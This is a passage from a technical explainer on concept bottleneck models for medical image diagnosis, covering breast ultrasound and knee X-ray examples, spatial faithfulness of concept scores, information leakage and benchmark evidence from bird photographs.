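# Concept bottleneck models in medical imaging: spatially unfaithful concepts and weak supervision with lesion masks

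## How a concept bottleneck model diagnoses from an image

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that reaches a diagnosis in two steps. It first scores an image for a fixed list of named findings, called concepts, such as an irregular margin around a breast lump or a bone spur in a knee. It then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. The scores are the bottleneck because information from the image can affect the diagnosis only through them.

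Most medical image classifiers lack this middle layer and map pixels directly to a probability of disease, which gives a radiologist little basis for disputing the result. With a CBM, she can read the findings behind the result and overrule any that look wrong. Researchers had built such models by 2009 to recognise faces and identify animals, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. The name and current form come from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), in which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues turned a modern network into a CBM by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept.

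The concept predictor g takes an image x and returns a score for each of k concepts, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f takes those scores and returns the diagnosis, ŷ = f(g(x)). Two images with identical concept scores therefore get the same diagnosis, however different they look.

### One ultrasound image, step by step

This example follows the layout of the breast ultrasound model in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026). That model has 16 concepts. The example uses three, which are enough to follow the arithmetic, and its scores and weights are invented.

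A backbone, which is a general-purpose image network pretrained on everyday photographs, converts the 224 × 224 pixel image into a coarser grid of 14 × 14 cells with 112 numbers in each cell. These numbers encode local texture, edges and brightness, but people can't interpret them directly. For each concept, the model then takes a weighted sum of the 112 numbers in each cell, using the same weights in every cell (a 1 × 1 convolution). This produces a concept map of 196 values for each of "irregular shape", "spiculated margin" (sharp lines radiating from the mass) and "posterior shadowing" (a dark column beneath the mass).

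Pooling reduces each map to one number. Tonmoy and colleagues average the highest quarter of the cells, 49 out of 196. Suppose that on the map for irregular shape those 49 cells average 1.4 and the other 147 average about −1.7. The pooled score is then 1.4. The choice of pooling rule matters a good deal, since averaging all the cells would give −0.9. A sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−s), turns the pooled score s into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 1.4 becomes 0.80, while −0.9 would become 0.29.

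The last step is a linear classifier. It multiplies each concept probability by a fixed weight and adds up the products.

| Concept | Pooled score | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 1.4 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 1.44 |
| Spiculated margin | 0.4 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| Posterior shadowing | −1.1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.23 |

The contributions sum to 3.17. Adding a constant of −2.6, the classifier's score when no concept is present, gives 0.57, which a sigmoid converts to a probability of malignancy of 0.64. The table is the explanation. It shows that the margin and shape contributed most to the diagnosis and that the shadowing had little effect.

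The table doesn't include locations, though. Pooling keeps the 49 highest values and discards their positions, so the same values in a corner of the image, far from any lump, would have produced the same 0.80.

### Training the two parts

A CBM needs training examples that carry both concept labels c and a diagnosis y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images while f learns to predict the diagnosis from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use, at which point f has to work with g's imperfect scores in place of the true values it learned from. Sequential training removes this mismatch: g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g actually produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising a single sum,

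L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where L_Y penalises errors in the diagnosis, L_C penalises errors in each concept j, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary classifier whose middle layer means nothing in particular. As it grows, the result approaches sequential training. In between, errors in the diagnosis can reshape the concept scores, which may help accuracy and may also pull a score away from what its name means.

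The medical test was grading knee osteoarthritis from 36,369 X-rays. Each X-ray was labelled with a severity grade from 0 to 3 and ten concepts, including joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification. The sequential and joint models predicted the grade with a root mean square error (the typical size of an error, with large errors weighted more) of 0.418, compared with 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for a standard network without concepts. The sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On a second task, naming bird species, the best concept bottleneck model was less accurate than the standard network, misidentifying 19.9% of the birds compared with 17.5%.

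The knee is probably a favourable case, because radiologists grade severity by looking at those same concepts, so the concepts nearly define the grade. Breast cancer is different, since pathology settles the diagnosis and ultrasound findings are only evidence for it. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a bottleneck to a strong image encoder lowered the AUROC on a breast ultrasound dataset from 93.5% to 91.8%. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random malignant case above a random benign one; 50% is chance.) The paper's own model avoids this drop, reaching 94.2%, by predicting the diagnosis directly from the image features as well as the concepts. However, it is not strictly a CBM, because changing a concept score does not change its predicted diagnosis.

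### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues call this kind of change an intervention. A clinician replaces a concept score with her own judgement, and the model recomputes the diagnosis. In the invented example, suppose a radiologist looks at the lump and finds no spiculation. She changes the spiculation score from 0.60 to 0, which removes the margin's contribution of 1.50 and leaves the other contributions unchanged. The total falls from 0.57 to −0.93, and the probability of malignancy drops from 0.64 to 0.28.

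On the knee X-rays, correcting just two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections with a program that inserted the true values, taken mostly from a single radiologist's readings. The independent model gained most when the program replaced all ten concepts, as expected, since its label predictor had been trained on true values. When λ was very small in joint training, however, inserting the correct concepts made the grades slightly worse. A linear label predictor also responded less well to corrections than a small nonlinear one, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain. Linear predictors are common in medical CBMs because their weights are easy to read.

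In 2024 Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues applied the idea to breast lesions in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, using 8,854 images from 994 women. Their network first finds and outlines a lesion, then scores five concepts, then predicts cancer. They trained these stages sequentially, freezing each before starting the next. In the abstract they report that intervention raised the AUROC from 0.876 to 0.885, but in their detailed results the linear CBM starts at 0.863 and reaches 0.885 after correction. The 0.876 figure appears only for a comparison network without concepts, under a stricter rule for matching a detected lesion to the true outline. The gain is therefore larger than the abstract reports, but it depends on a particular way of correcting.

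Bunnell and colleagues tried two sizes of correction. A minimal correction gives the right answer for a wrong concept a probability of 0.51, and a maximal correction gives it 0.99. The minimal correction produced the AUROC of 0.885, while the maximal one lowered the AUROC to 0.839, which is worse than leaving the errors uncorrected. They think this is probably because the cancer classifier had learned from intermediate scores and had rarely seen such extreme values. This is awkward for clinical use, since a radiologist who is certain that a margin is spiculated would naturally enter it as certain.

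Bunnell and colleagues also tested a version with a side channel, an extra unit in the bottleneck that has no concept label and can carry any information that helps the diagnosis. It had the best uncorrected AUROC of their concept models, 0.875, and minimal corrections left it at 0.875. They read this as a sign that the cancer classifier was ignoring the named concepts in favour of the unnamed unit, in which case the concepts did not explain the diagnosis.

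Intervention may not require a bottleneck. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcinkevičs, 2023) describes a way to edit concepts inside networks that have no concept layer. After some extra training, chest X-ray classifiers of this kind responded to corrections as well as CBMs did and diagnosed better. However, only a strict CBM guarantees that the image affects the diagnosis solely through the concepts.

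### The clinical vocabularies

This design suits medicine because many specialties already describe images with agreed terms. For breast imaging, the standard is BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, which the American College of Radiology maintains. The college's *Ultrasound Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists five headings for describing a mass.

| Descriptor | Terms | Where the reader looks |
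|---|---|---|
| Shape | Oval, lobulated, round, irregular | The overall outline of the mass |
| Orientation | Parallel, non-parallel | The width of the mass against its depth |
| Margin | Circumscribed (sharp all the way round), or indistinct, angular, microlobulated, spiculated | The border with the surrounding tissue |
| Echo pattern | Anechoic (no internal echoes), hypoechoic, isoechoic, hyperechoic, heterogeneous, mixed solid and cystic | The inside of the mass |
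| Posterior features | None, enhancement (brighter), shadowing (darker) | The tissue deep to the mass, against tissue at the same depth beside it |

The last row matters for any question about location, because the right place to look for a concept is not always the lesion itself. For example, a radiologist judges shadowing by looking underneath the lesion and comparing that area with the areas on either side.

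These terms help distinguish malignant from benign lesions. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported on a Duke University study of 403 breast lesions in which 86% of masses with spiculated margins were malignant, compared with 69% of those with non-parallel orientation and 62% of those with irregular shape. In a much larger and newer study, *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected BI-RADS descriptors for 9,941 patients and retrained their model with one group of descriptors missing at a time. The margin again mattered most, and leaving it out lowered the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.781.

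BI-RADS also has a scale for the overall assessment. Category 3 means a likelihood of cancer of at most 2%, category 4 means above 2% but below 95%, and category 5 means at least 95%. Categories 4 and 5 both call for a biopsy. If the 0.64 and 0.28 in the invented example are taken as likelihoods, both fall in category 4, so the radiologist's correction would have changed the model's output substantially but the patient would still have been referred for a biopsy.

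The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) changes the vocabulary. It brings back "lobulated" as a shape and drops the "combined" posterior pattern, because a mass with any shadowing should count as shadowing. Public datasets still follow the older list. *Curated benchmark dataset for ultrasound based breast lesion analysis* (Pawłowska, Ćwierz-Pieńkowska and colleagues, 2024) describes BrEaST, a dataset often used in this field. It covers 256 patients in Poland, with 154 benign lesions, 98 cancers and 4 normal scans. Seven of its masses are labelled "combined". Only 33 have a spiculated margin, which gives a model few examples of the most informative sign on the list.

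Experts also disagree about what they see. Bunnell and colleagues had a second radiologist re-read some of their images and measured agreement with Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was 0.730 for margin and 0.309 for posterior features. Their concept predictor did well on margin (AUROC 0.916) but poorly on posterior features (0.616). Noisy labels are one plausible reason for the difference, though posterior features may just be harder to detect.

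In dermatology, the concepts come from dermoscopy, close-up photography of the skin through a magnifying, illuminated lens. Typical criteria for melanoma are an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil, irregular streaks, and irregular dots and globules. The public dataset PH2 has 200 such photographs with labels for eight concepts.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses 13 findings from the CheXpert dataset to predict whether a chest X-ray is normal. A non-expert can recognize some of them, such as a fracture or a support device in the patient's chest. Recognizing cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, takes a nurse or physician, and other findings take a radiologist. The labels come from the text of radiology reports.

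### Concept labels, lesion masks and concept locations

A report that mentions cardiomegaly provides a concept label, which records that the finding is present somewhere in the image. Standard CBM training uses only labels of this kind. A lesion mask is a binary image that marks which pixels belong to the lesion but does not describe the lesion's properties. A concept location label would mark the pixels where one particular concept is visible, such as the spiculated stretch of border or the column in shadow. BrEaST has concept labels and lesion masks but no outlines for individual concepts, which Tonmoy and colleagues note are rarely available in breast ultrasound and seldom feasible to make. They therefore use the lesion mask as weak supervision, meaning a coarser label than they would ideally have.

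"Weakly supervised" can mislead here, because much recent work under that name uses fewer concept labels but does not address location. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, train a model without concept labels for individual images. They start from a table of how often each concept occurs in each class. For example, 97% of melanomas in PH2 have an atypical pigment network. During training they draw random stand-in labels from those frequencies, and they penalise the model when its average concept scores for a class differ from the table. On PH2 this gave a concept F1 score (a balance of missed findings and false alarms, out of 100) of 69.0, against 75.4 for a model trained with full concept labels. Ready-made image-and-text models, including some built for medical images, scored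 at most 44 without such training.

This is a respectable result for a method that uses no labelled concepts, but the CBM built on these scores diagnosed less well than a fully labelled one, with an F1 of 45.2 on PH2 compared with 77.1. The frequency table also doesn't specify where a concept appears in the image, or which melanomas have the atypical network. A model that recognised melanoma by a different sign, anywhere in the photograph, could raise its score for "atypical pigment network" on every melanoma and still match the table.

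Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, combine a few real concept labels with frequencies of the same kind. They also set the initial weights of the diagnosis step from clinical statistics. Each concept's initial weight is the log-odds of malignancy when the concept is present minus the log-odds when it is absent. These initial weights accounted for most of the benefit. With concept labels for 10% of patients, the average concept AUROC for masses on mammograms was 0.741, compared with 0.619 for a standard CBM with the same labels. The two models scored 0.787 and 0.650 on calcifications, and 0.642 and 0.597 on lung nodules in CT scans. The method saves somewhat less annotation than "10%" suggests, because the best-performing frequencies came from the concept labels of the training patients as a group. Frequencies based on general radiological knowledge performed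 worse on the mammograms.

Ma and Gilhuijs give the model only a crop around the lesion, which for lung nodules is a 48-millimetre cube, so it cannot respond to a marker in the far corner of the scan. It could still respond to something in the crop other than the lesion, since a 10-millimetre nodule fills a tiny fraction of the cube. They measured whether the concept scores were right but did not check which part of the cube the scores came from.

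### Built-in explanations and maps computed afterwards

Saliency maps are the older way to find where a network's evidence lies. After training, a separate procedure estimates how strongly each part of the image influenced the output and displays the estimates as a heat map. Ma and Gilhuijs point out that these maps show where a model focuses but not what it found there. If the map highlights the edge of a lump, for example, the model could have responded to a spiculated margin, an angular margin, or a measurement mark left by the sonographer.

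Saliency maps can still expose a problem. When Zhong and colleagues trained their model without BI-RADS descriptors, its heat maps often highlighted irrelevant structures in cases it diagnosed correctly. With descriptors, the maps were more compact and overlapped the lesion better. This is suggestive, but the evidence comes from a handful of images, and the maps are themselves estimates made by a procedure outside the model.

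A CBM calculates the diagnosis from the concept scores, so the 1.50 for spiculated margin is exactly what entered the sum, not an estimate. Koh and colleagues also tried to recover concepts from a network trained without them. On the knee X-rays, the recovered concepts had an error of 0.68, against 0.53 in the bottleneck models. This exactness covers only the step from concepts to diagnosis. How the model got from pixels to a score of 0.60 for spiculated margin is as opaque as in any other network. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still show high concept accuracy if the test images share them.

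### Faithful, plausible, trusted, trustworthy

A concept score is spatially faithful if it depends on the image region where the concept is visible, and not on other regions. A concept map is spatially plausible if it highlights the region an expert would expect, regardless of which regions the score depends on. The overlap between the map and a lesion mask measures plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires altering the image, for example by replacing the tissue away from the lesion, and checking whether the score changes.

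A concept map can be plausible without being faithful because each cell in the 14 × 14 grid draws on far more of the image than the patch it sits over. The map for posterior shadowing might be active in the right band beneath the lump while its values depend on the lump's outline. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Tonmoy and colleagues use "spatial faithfulness" for the share of a concept map's activation that falls inside zones drawn from the lesion mask, which is plausibility by the definitions above.

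The word "trust" is used in a similarly loose way. Trust is a radiologist's readiness to act on the model's output, whereas trustworthiness is roughly whether the model deserves to be acted on. Bunnell and colleagues write that their design increases radiologists' trust, but no radiologist used the model in their study, which they list as a limitation. An increase would have been good news only if the model was right for the right reasons, because a convincing map would also raise trust in a score that comes from the wrong part of the image.

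## Why training leaves the location of the evidence open

The training objective of a CBM adds the errors in the concept scores to the errors in the diagnosis. Neither term depends on which part of the image the model used. A model that scores "posterior shadowing" correctly from the tissue under the lump therefore has the same loss as one that gets the same scores from a printed label in the corner.

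Pooling and large receptive fields allow a model to predict a concept from evidence in the wrong part of the image. Correlated concepts and joint training mean that relying on this evidence can lower the loss. These four properties are separate, so a remedy for one may not address the others.

### Pooling discards position

Suppose two models process the same ultrasound image and produce these 4 × 4 concept maps for "irregular shape". The lesion lies under the four central cells.

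```
Map A: peak on the lesion          Map B: peak in a corner

-1.7  -1.7  -1.7  -1.7              2.0   1.6  -1.7  -1.7
-1.7   2.0   1.6  -1.7              1.2   0.8  -1.7  -1.7
-1.7   1.2   0.8  -1.7             -1.7  -1.7  -1.7  -1.7
-1.7  -1.7  -1.7  -1.7             -1.7  -1.7  -1.7  -1.7
```

Top-25% pooling averages the four highest of the 16 cells. Both maps give 1.4, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.80. If the mass is irregular, the concept loss (cross-entropy, here −ln 0.80) is 0.22 for both maps. Averaging all 16 cells also gives both maps the same score, −0.93.

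Further training doesn't correct map B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pooled score is 0.80 − 1 = −0.20, and pooling divides it equally among the four highest cells, so each gets −0.05 and the other twelve get zero. In map B those four cells are in the corner, so the next training step strengthens the model's response to whatever pattern lies there.

This argument requires that the pooling rule give the same result when cells swap places, and that the loss depend on the map only through the pooled score. Maximum, average and top-quarter pooling all meet the first condition. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a common variant that averages the backbone's features over all locations and then computes the concept scores. This is equivalent to averaging a concept map, because averaging and weighting can be done in either order.

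*Towards Cognitively Plausible Concept Learning*, which proposes a CBM with anatomical constraints and tests it on birds, attributes the "spatial grounding failure" of standard CBMs to global pooling. This seems to be only half of the explanation. Pooling allows a model to use evidence from the wrong part of the image, but the training images must also contain something there that correlates with the concept. A map that peaked in the corner of every image would mark the concept as present in every image, and its loss would be high. For the loss to stay low, the corner has to contain something that tends to appear only when the concept is present.

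### Correlated concepts can stand in for each other

The evidence a model uses for one concept often belongs to another. If nearly every spiculated mass in a training set also casts a shadow, a model can score shadowing from the border of the mass, or spiculation from the dark column beneath it, and be right nearly every time.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, try to put a number on "nearly". Their Theorem 6.1 supposes that a model already predicts some concepts perfectly and has to score one more, concept j. It can use rules of the form "if known concept i has value r, predict value q for concept j", where the values are 1 for present and 0 for absent. The theorem requires s different rules that meet two conditions:

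- When a rule applies, its prediction is right with probability at least 1 − α.
- Each rule applies to at least a fraction β of the images.

It then states that some predictor of concept j uses only the known concepts and has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

The α term accounts for mistakes made when a rule applies, and (1 − β)^s is meant to account for the images where no rule applies. With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 5, the bound is 0.05 + 0.031, or about 0.08. A model could then score concept j correctly on about 92% of images without using any pixel that shows concept j.

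The proof, in the paper's appendix, builds this predictor, which goes through the rules in order, follows the first one that applies, and guesses "absent" if none does. The proof calculates the chance that no rule applies by multiplying the separate chances, which is valid only if the rules apply independently of one another. It also assumes that a rule is equally reliable whether or not earlier rules applied. The theorem states neither condition, and without them it is false. For example, suppose five known concepts are copies of each other and present in half the images. Concept j is present in 95% of the images that contain them and in half of the images that don't. All five rules meet the stated conditions, but the lowest possible error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275, more than three times the bound.

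Adding independence as a condition makes the bound hold but also makes it much less interesting, at least for these values. Two independent signs that each appear in half the images appear together in a quarter of them, so they can't predict opposite values of concept j with 95% reliability. All five rules must therefore predict the same value. By the proof's arithmetic, concept j then has that value in at least about 92% of images, so a predictor that ignored the image and always gave that value would meet the bound.

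A simpler version of the idea still holds. Suppose that when one known concept is present, concept j is present with probability at least 1 − α, and when the known concept is absent, concept j is absent with probability at least 1 − α. Predicting concept j by copying the known concept's score then gives an error of at most α, with no assumption about independence. Raman and colleagues give an example of this kind. In a dataset of fruit that has cherries but no strawberries, "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together, so α is zero and training on those images cannot separate them.

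This shows that a stand-in predictor exists, but training may not find it. The concept loss penalises the stand-in on images where the two concepts disagree, so the outcome depends on the number of such images. BrEaST has 252 lesions. If two concepts disagreed on 5% of them, the model would have to learn the difference from about 13 images. The 16 yes-or-no concepts that Tonmoy and colleagues use have 65,536 combinations. Many of these are impossible, since a mass can't be both oval and round, but 252 lesions can cover only a small part of the rest. Larger and more varied datasets should weaken this mechanism, and Raman and colleagues' measurements suggest that they do.

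### A cell can draw on most of the image

The way convolutional networks compute a concept map does not justify treating a peak over the lesion as a sign that the evidence came from the lesion, even though the map looks like a coarse copy of the image.

Each layer calculates a cell from a small window of cells in the layer below. Those cells depend on windows of their own, so the patch of image behind a single cell widens with every layer. This patch is the cell's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width for a simple chain of L layers as

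r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ ⋯ sₗ₋₁,

where kₗ is the width of the window in layer l and sₗ is the stride, the number of cells the window moves between one output and the next. Three layers with windows of width 3 and strides of 2 give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels. The strides multiply, which is why the width grows so quickly.

Araujo and colleagues calculate that the receptive field is 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50, a widely used backbone, and 1,311 pixels wide for Inception-v3. Medical CBMs often work with images 224 pixels wide, for which ResNet-50 ends in a 7 × 7 grid. The receptive field of even the top-left cell extends to pixel 243, beyond the far edge of the image, so every pixel can affect every cell. EfficientNet-B2, the backbone that Tonmoy and colleagues use, also has blocks that average each channel over the whole grid and use the result to rescale all the cells, so a change in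 one corner can alter the values everywhere.

The pixels in a cell's receptive field do not all affect its value equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a cell's value changes when each pixel changes slightly. The influence follows a bell curve centred on the cell, because a central pixel can affect the cell through many paths across the layers, while a pixel at the edge of the field has very few. For n layers with equal weights, windows of width k and strides of 1, the standard deviation of this curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers with windows of width 3 have a receptive field 41 pixels wide and a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence comes from the central 15 pixels. As layers are added, the full field grows in proportion to n, but the effective field grows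 only in proportion to √n.

This makes the strongest version of the receptive-field argument less likely, in which a peak over the lesion comes entirely from a distant corner. It doesn't restore the simple reading of the map. The bell curve describes networks with uniform or random weights, and Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grows during training. Also, the regions that a CBM for ultrasound most needs to separate are next to each other, since the shadow begins where the lump ends. A fairly small effective field is enough to mix them. (Raman and colleagues' controlled tests suggest that a network's depth matters more than the nominal size of its receptive field.)

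A training penalty can move the activation's peak in the grid onto the lesion, but it does not restrict which pixels the network uses to produce that activation.

### The diagnosis loss reshapes the concept scores

Joint training adds a pull towards the diagnosis. Consider one concept with pooled score s, probability p, true label c and weight w in a linear label predictor, and suppose both losses are cross-entropies. The gradient of the joint loss with respect to s is then

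λ(p − c) + (ŷ − y) · w · p(1 − p).

The first term brings the score closer to the concept label. The second moves it in whichever direction improves the diagnosis.

The invented lesion from the previous section, where spiculated margin had a weight of 2.5, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the lesion is a cancer with no spicules, so c = 0 and y = 1. The concept term pushes the spiculation score p down, while the diagnosis term pushes it up, because a higher score moves the predicted probability of malignancy closer to 1. If everything else stays fixed, the two terms balance when p is about 0.28 for λ = 1 and about 0.83 for λ = 0.1. In the second case, the model predicts spiculation on a lesion that has none. For a benign lesion with the same other scores, both terms push p down, and it approaches zero.

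The score for an absent sign therefore comes to depend on whether the lesion is malignant. The network can produce that difference only if cancers and benign lesions differ visibly, but the gradient does not constrain where in the image they differ. This effect also occurs only if the named concepts leave part of the diagnosis unexplained. Otherwise, ŷ would already be close to y and the second term would almost vanish.

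Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a strong effect of this kind on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They compared models trained with a single concept in the bottleneck with a predictor given that concept's true value. The table gives the error in the predicted severity grade, with λ = 1 for the joint models.

| What the label predictor received | Error with one concept (range over ten concepts) | Error with all ten |
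|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Scores from joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |

A jointly trained score for any single concept predicted the grade much better than the concept itself did, and nearly as well as all ten joint scores together, so it clearly contained information beyond the concept it was named for. Scores from the sequential models also predicted the grade slightly better than the true values did for nine of the ten concepts, although their concept predictor was trained without grades. Margeloiu and colleagues treat these results as similar to those from the true values. A small advantage is unsurprising, since a score of 0.6 or 0.9 can convey how marked a finding is, unlike a category.

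These figures do not show where the extra information came from. It could all have come from the knee joint itself, for example if the "bone spurs" score partly measured the gap between the bones. Separate training would stop the diagnosis objective from influencing the concept scores, but it would not change pooling, correlated concepts or receptive fields.

### What locality requires

Raman and colleagues define the local region of a concept in an image as a minimal set of pixels from which one can fully predict the concept. If Rⱼ(x) is that region for concept j in image x, the concept predictor g respects locality when

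gⱼ(x′) = gⱼ(x) for every image x′ that matches x on Rⱼ(x).

In other words, any change outside the region should leave the score unchanged.

The definition doesn't always give a single region. One clear spicule is enough to show that a margin is spiculated, so a mass with six of them has several minimal regions. To show that a margin is *not* spiculated, a reader has to check the whole border, so the region depends on whether the concept is present. The phrase "fully predict" is also ambiguous when concepts are correlated. If spiculation and shadowing always occur together in a dataset, the shadow fully predicts the spiculation and qualifies as its local region. Excluding the shadow requires either reading "predict" as applying to any image a clinician might meet or specifying where the concept is visible. Both rely on medical knowledge, because the training data alone can't determine the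 region.

Leakage is a different fault that concerns the content of a score. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms using mutual information I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In task leakage, the score Ĉᵢ has more information about the diagnosis Y than the true concept Cᵢ does (I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)). In inter-concept leakage, the score has more information about some other concept Cⱼ than the true concept does (I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)). *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a broader definition that covers any information from outside the concept set.

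A score can leak the diagnosis even if it respects locality, meaning that all its evidence comes from the right place. For example, a score for irregular shape might depend only on the outline of the mass but be 0.95 for irregular cancers and 0.60 for irregular benign lumps. A score can also violate locality without leaking. If a clinic printed a small mark in the corner of every scan with shadowing, a model could read the mark and output exactly 1 or 0. The score would match the true label on every image and contain no other information, but all of its evidence would come from the wrong place.

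Tests for leakage can therefore miss misplaced evidence. One measure, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. It then checks whether the predicted scores of the least correlated concepts predict the label better than their true values do. The procedure compares scores with labels without altering the image.

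The printed mark is also a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being medical evidence for it. Shortcuts often break locality, but they can also lie inside the correct region. For example, sonographers place measurement marks on the edge of a lump, where a model should look to assess the margin. A model can also break locality without a shortcut, for example by using real spicules to score shadowing. Raman and colleagues distinguish the two problems by their effects, since shortcuts can harm performance on new data, while broken locality can make the explanation wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that shortcuts affect all neural networks, so treating them as a form of leakage hides their origin. Audits of hospital data have found shortcuts, and in those cases the same feature often damages both performance and explanation.

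### Concepts without a neat region

Some concepts cover most of the image. The mammogram labels that Harmanani and colleagues use include low, moderate and high breast density, which describe the tissue as a whole. Raman and colleagues accept that the local region of a global concept is every pixel, so any predictor automatically respects locality. For breast density, the sensible region is the breast rather than the whole image. A mammogram also has a dark background, often with printed labels, and locality is meant to rule out a density score that changes with those labels.

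Posterior shadowing appears beneath the lesion, so a rule that confined every concept to the lesion mask would put it in the wrong place. Tonmoy and colleagues assign it a band directly beneath the lesion, as tall as the lesion but limited to between 10 and 50 pixels. This is closer, but the band leaves out the lesion, which determines what counts as beneath it, and the tissue on either side, which the radiologist uses for comparison. If the tissue on both sides became equally dark, there would no longer be a shadow, and the concept's score should change even though no pixel in the band had changed.

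The margin raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. An indistinct margin is one where the lesion fades into the surrounding tissue, and nobody can see that from the lesion's pixels alone. Tonmoy and colleagues enlarge the mask by about two pixels on each side in a 224-pixel image, mainly to allow for imprecise outlines and the coarse grid of their concept map. Each cell of that grid covers 16 pixels, so rounding to the grid probably affects how much surrounding tissue falls in the zone more than the enlargement does. A long spicule could still extend well beyond the zone.

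Locality still makes sense in these cases, but the region must include everything needed for the comparison. This region is larger and less clearly defined than a lesion mask, so a strict test with a tight mask would count some correct behaviour as a failure.

### Is context legitimate evidence?

Allowing the model to use surrounding tissue raises the question of why it shouldn't use the rest of the image. Radiologists use context, and a model trained to estimate the probability of a concept should use everything relevant to it. Cross-entropy is lowest, on average, when the score equals the probability of the concept given the *whole* image, whereas locality requires a score based on the region alone. The two scores agree when the region is enough to tell whether the concept is present, but in ultrasound it often isn't. For example, when noise blurs the border of a mass, a strong shadow beneath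 it is a reason to think spicules more likely.

Sometimes the labelled feature isn't visible in the image, so the model has to rely on context. Raman and colleagues note that some photographs in their bird dataset hide the tail, so a model can only infer its colour from the rest of the bird. Margeloiu and colleagues explain that the dataset's concept labels apply to whole species, so a hidden tail still has a colour label that the model must match. Something similar can happen in medicine when a radiologist labels a lesion after viewing several images and the model receives only one of them.

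Raman and colleagues reply that a score inferred from context may be accurate but no longer reflects whether the named concept is present. A clinician reads "spiculated margin, 0.60" as a description of the border. If the border alone supports 0.40 and the rest comes from the shadow, the name is not an accurate description of what the model detected.

With a weight of 2.5, the extra 0.20 adds 0.50 to the malignancy score through the margin concept. The shadow also contributes through its own concept, so the model counts it twice. If the radiologist decides that there is no shadow and sets the shadow concept to zero, the 0.50 from the margin concept remains in the score.

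The objection is right about accuracy, but a concept score doesn't have to include context for the model to use it. The label predictor already combines the concepts, so a shadow can raise the probability of cancer through its own concept score. This fails only when the useful context isn't one of the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such gaps are normal and that a model has to encode the missing information somehow. In a bird experiment with only 22 named concepts, an independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%, with almost the same concept accuracy.

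The proposal is to keep this "benign leakage" in a separate part of the representation, which a clinician's correction does not change. Bunnell and colleagues' side channel seemed to make the classifier ignore the named concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for diagnostic errors that remain after a program has inserted all the true concept values, and the bird model then responded well to corrections. The paper's "localization" condition refers to a place in the model's internal representation, and the penalty does not tie any named concept to a region of the image.

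## Controlled tests on shapes, birds and everyday scenes

To check whether a concept score comes from the right part of an image, researchers need images labeled with the location of each visible concept. Few medical datasets have these labels, so most controlled experiments use photographs of birds, and some use computer-drawn shapes or photographs of everyday scenes.

The bird photographs come from CUB-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 images of 200 species. Annotators recorded 312 attributes, such as wing colour and bill shape, and placed a point on each of up to 15 body parts per bird. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 in *Measuring What Matters*. They found that 72 had used CUB, compared with 7 for the CheXpert chest X-rays and 6 for the knee X-rays, so much of the general evidence about CBMs comes from bird photographs.

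### Saliency maps and a first benchmark

In 2021 Margeloiu and colleagues used three methods to draw saliency maps for individual bird concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three methods. The photographs came from the training set, and the models had predicted the mapped concepts correctly in all of them.

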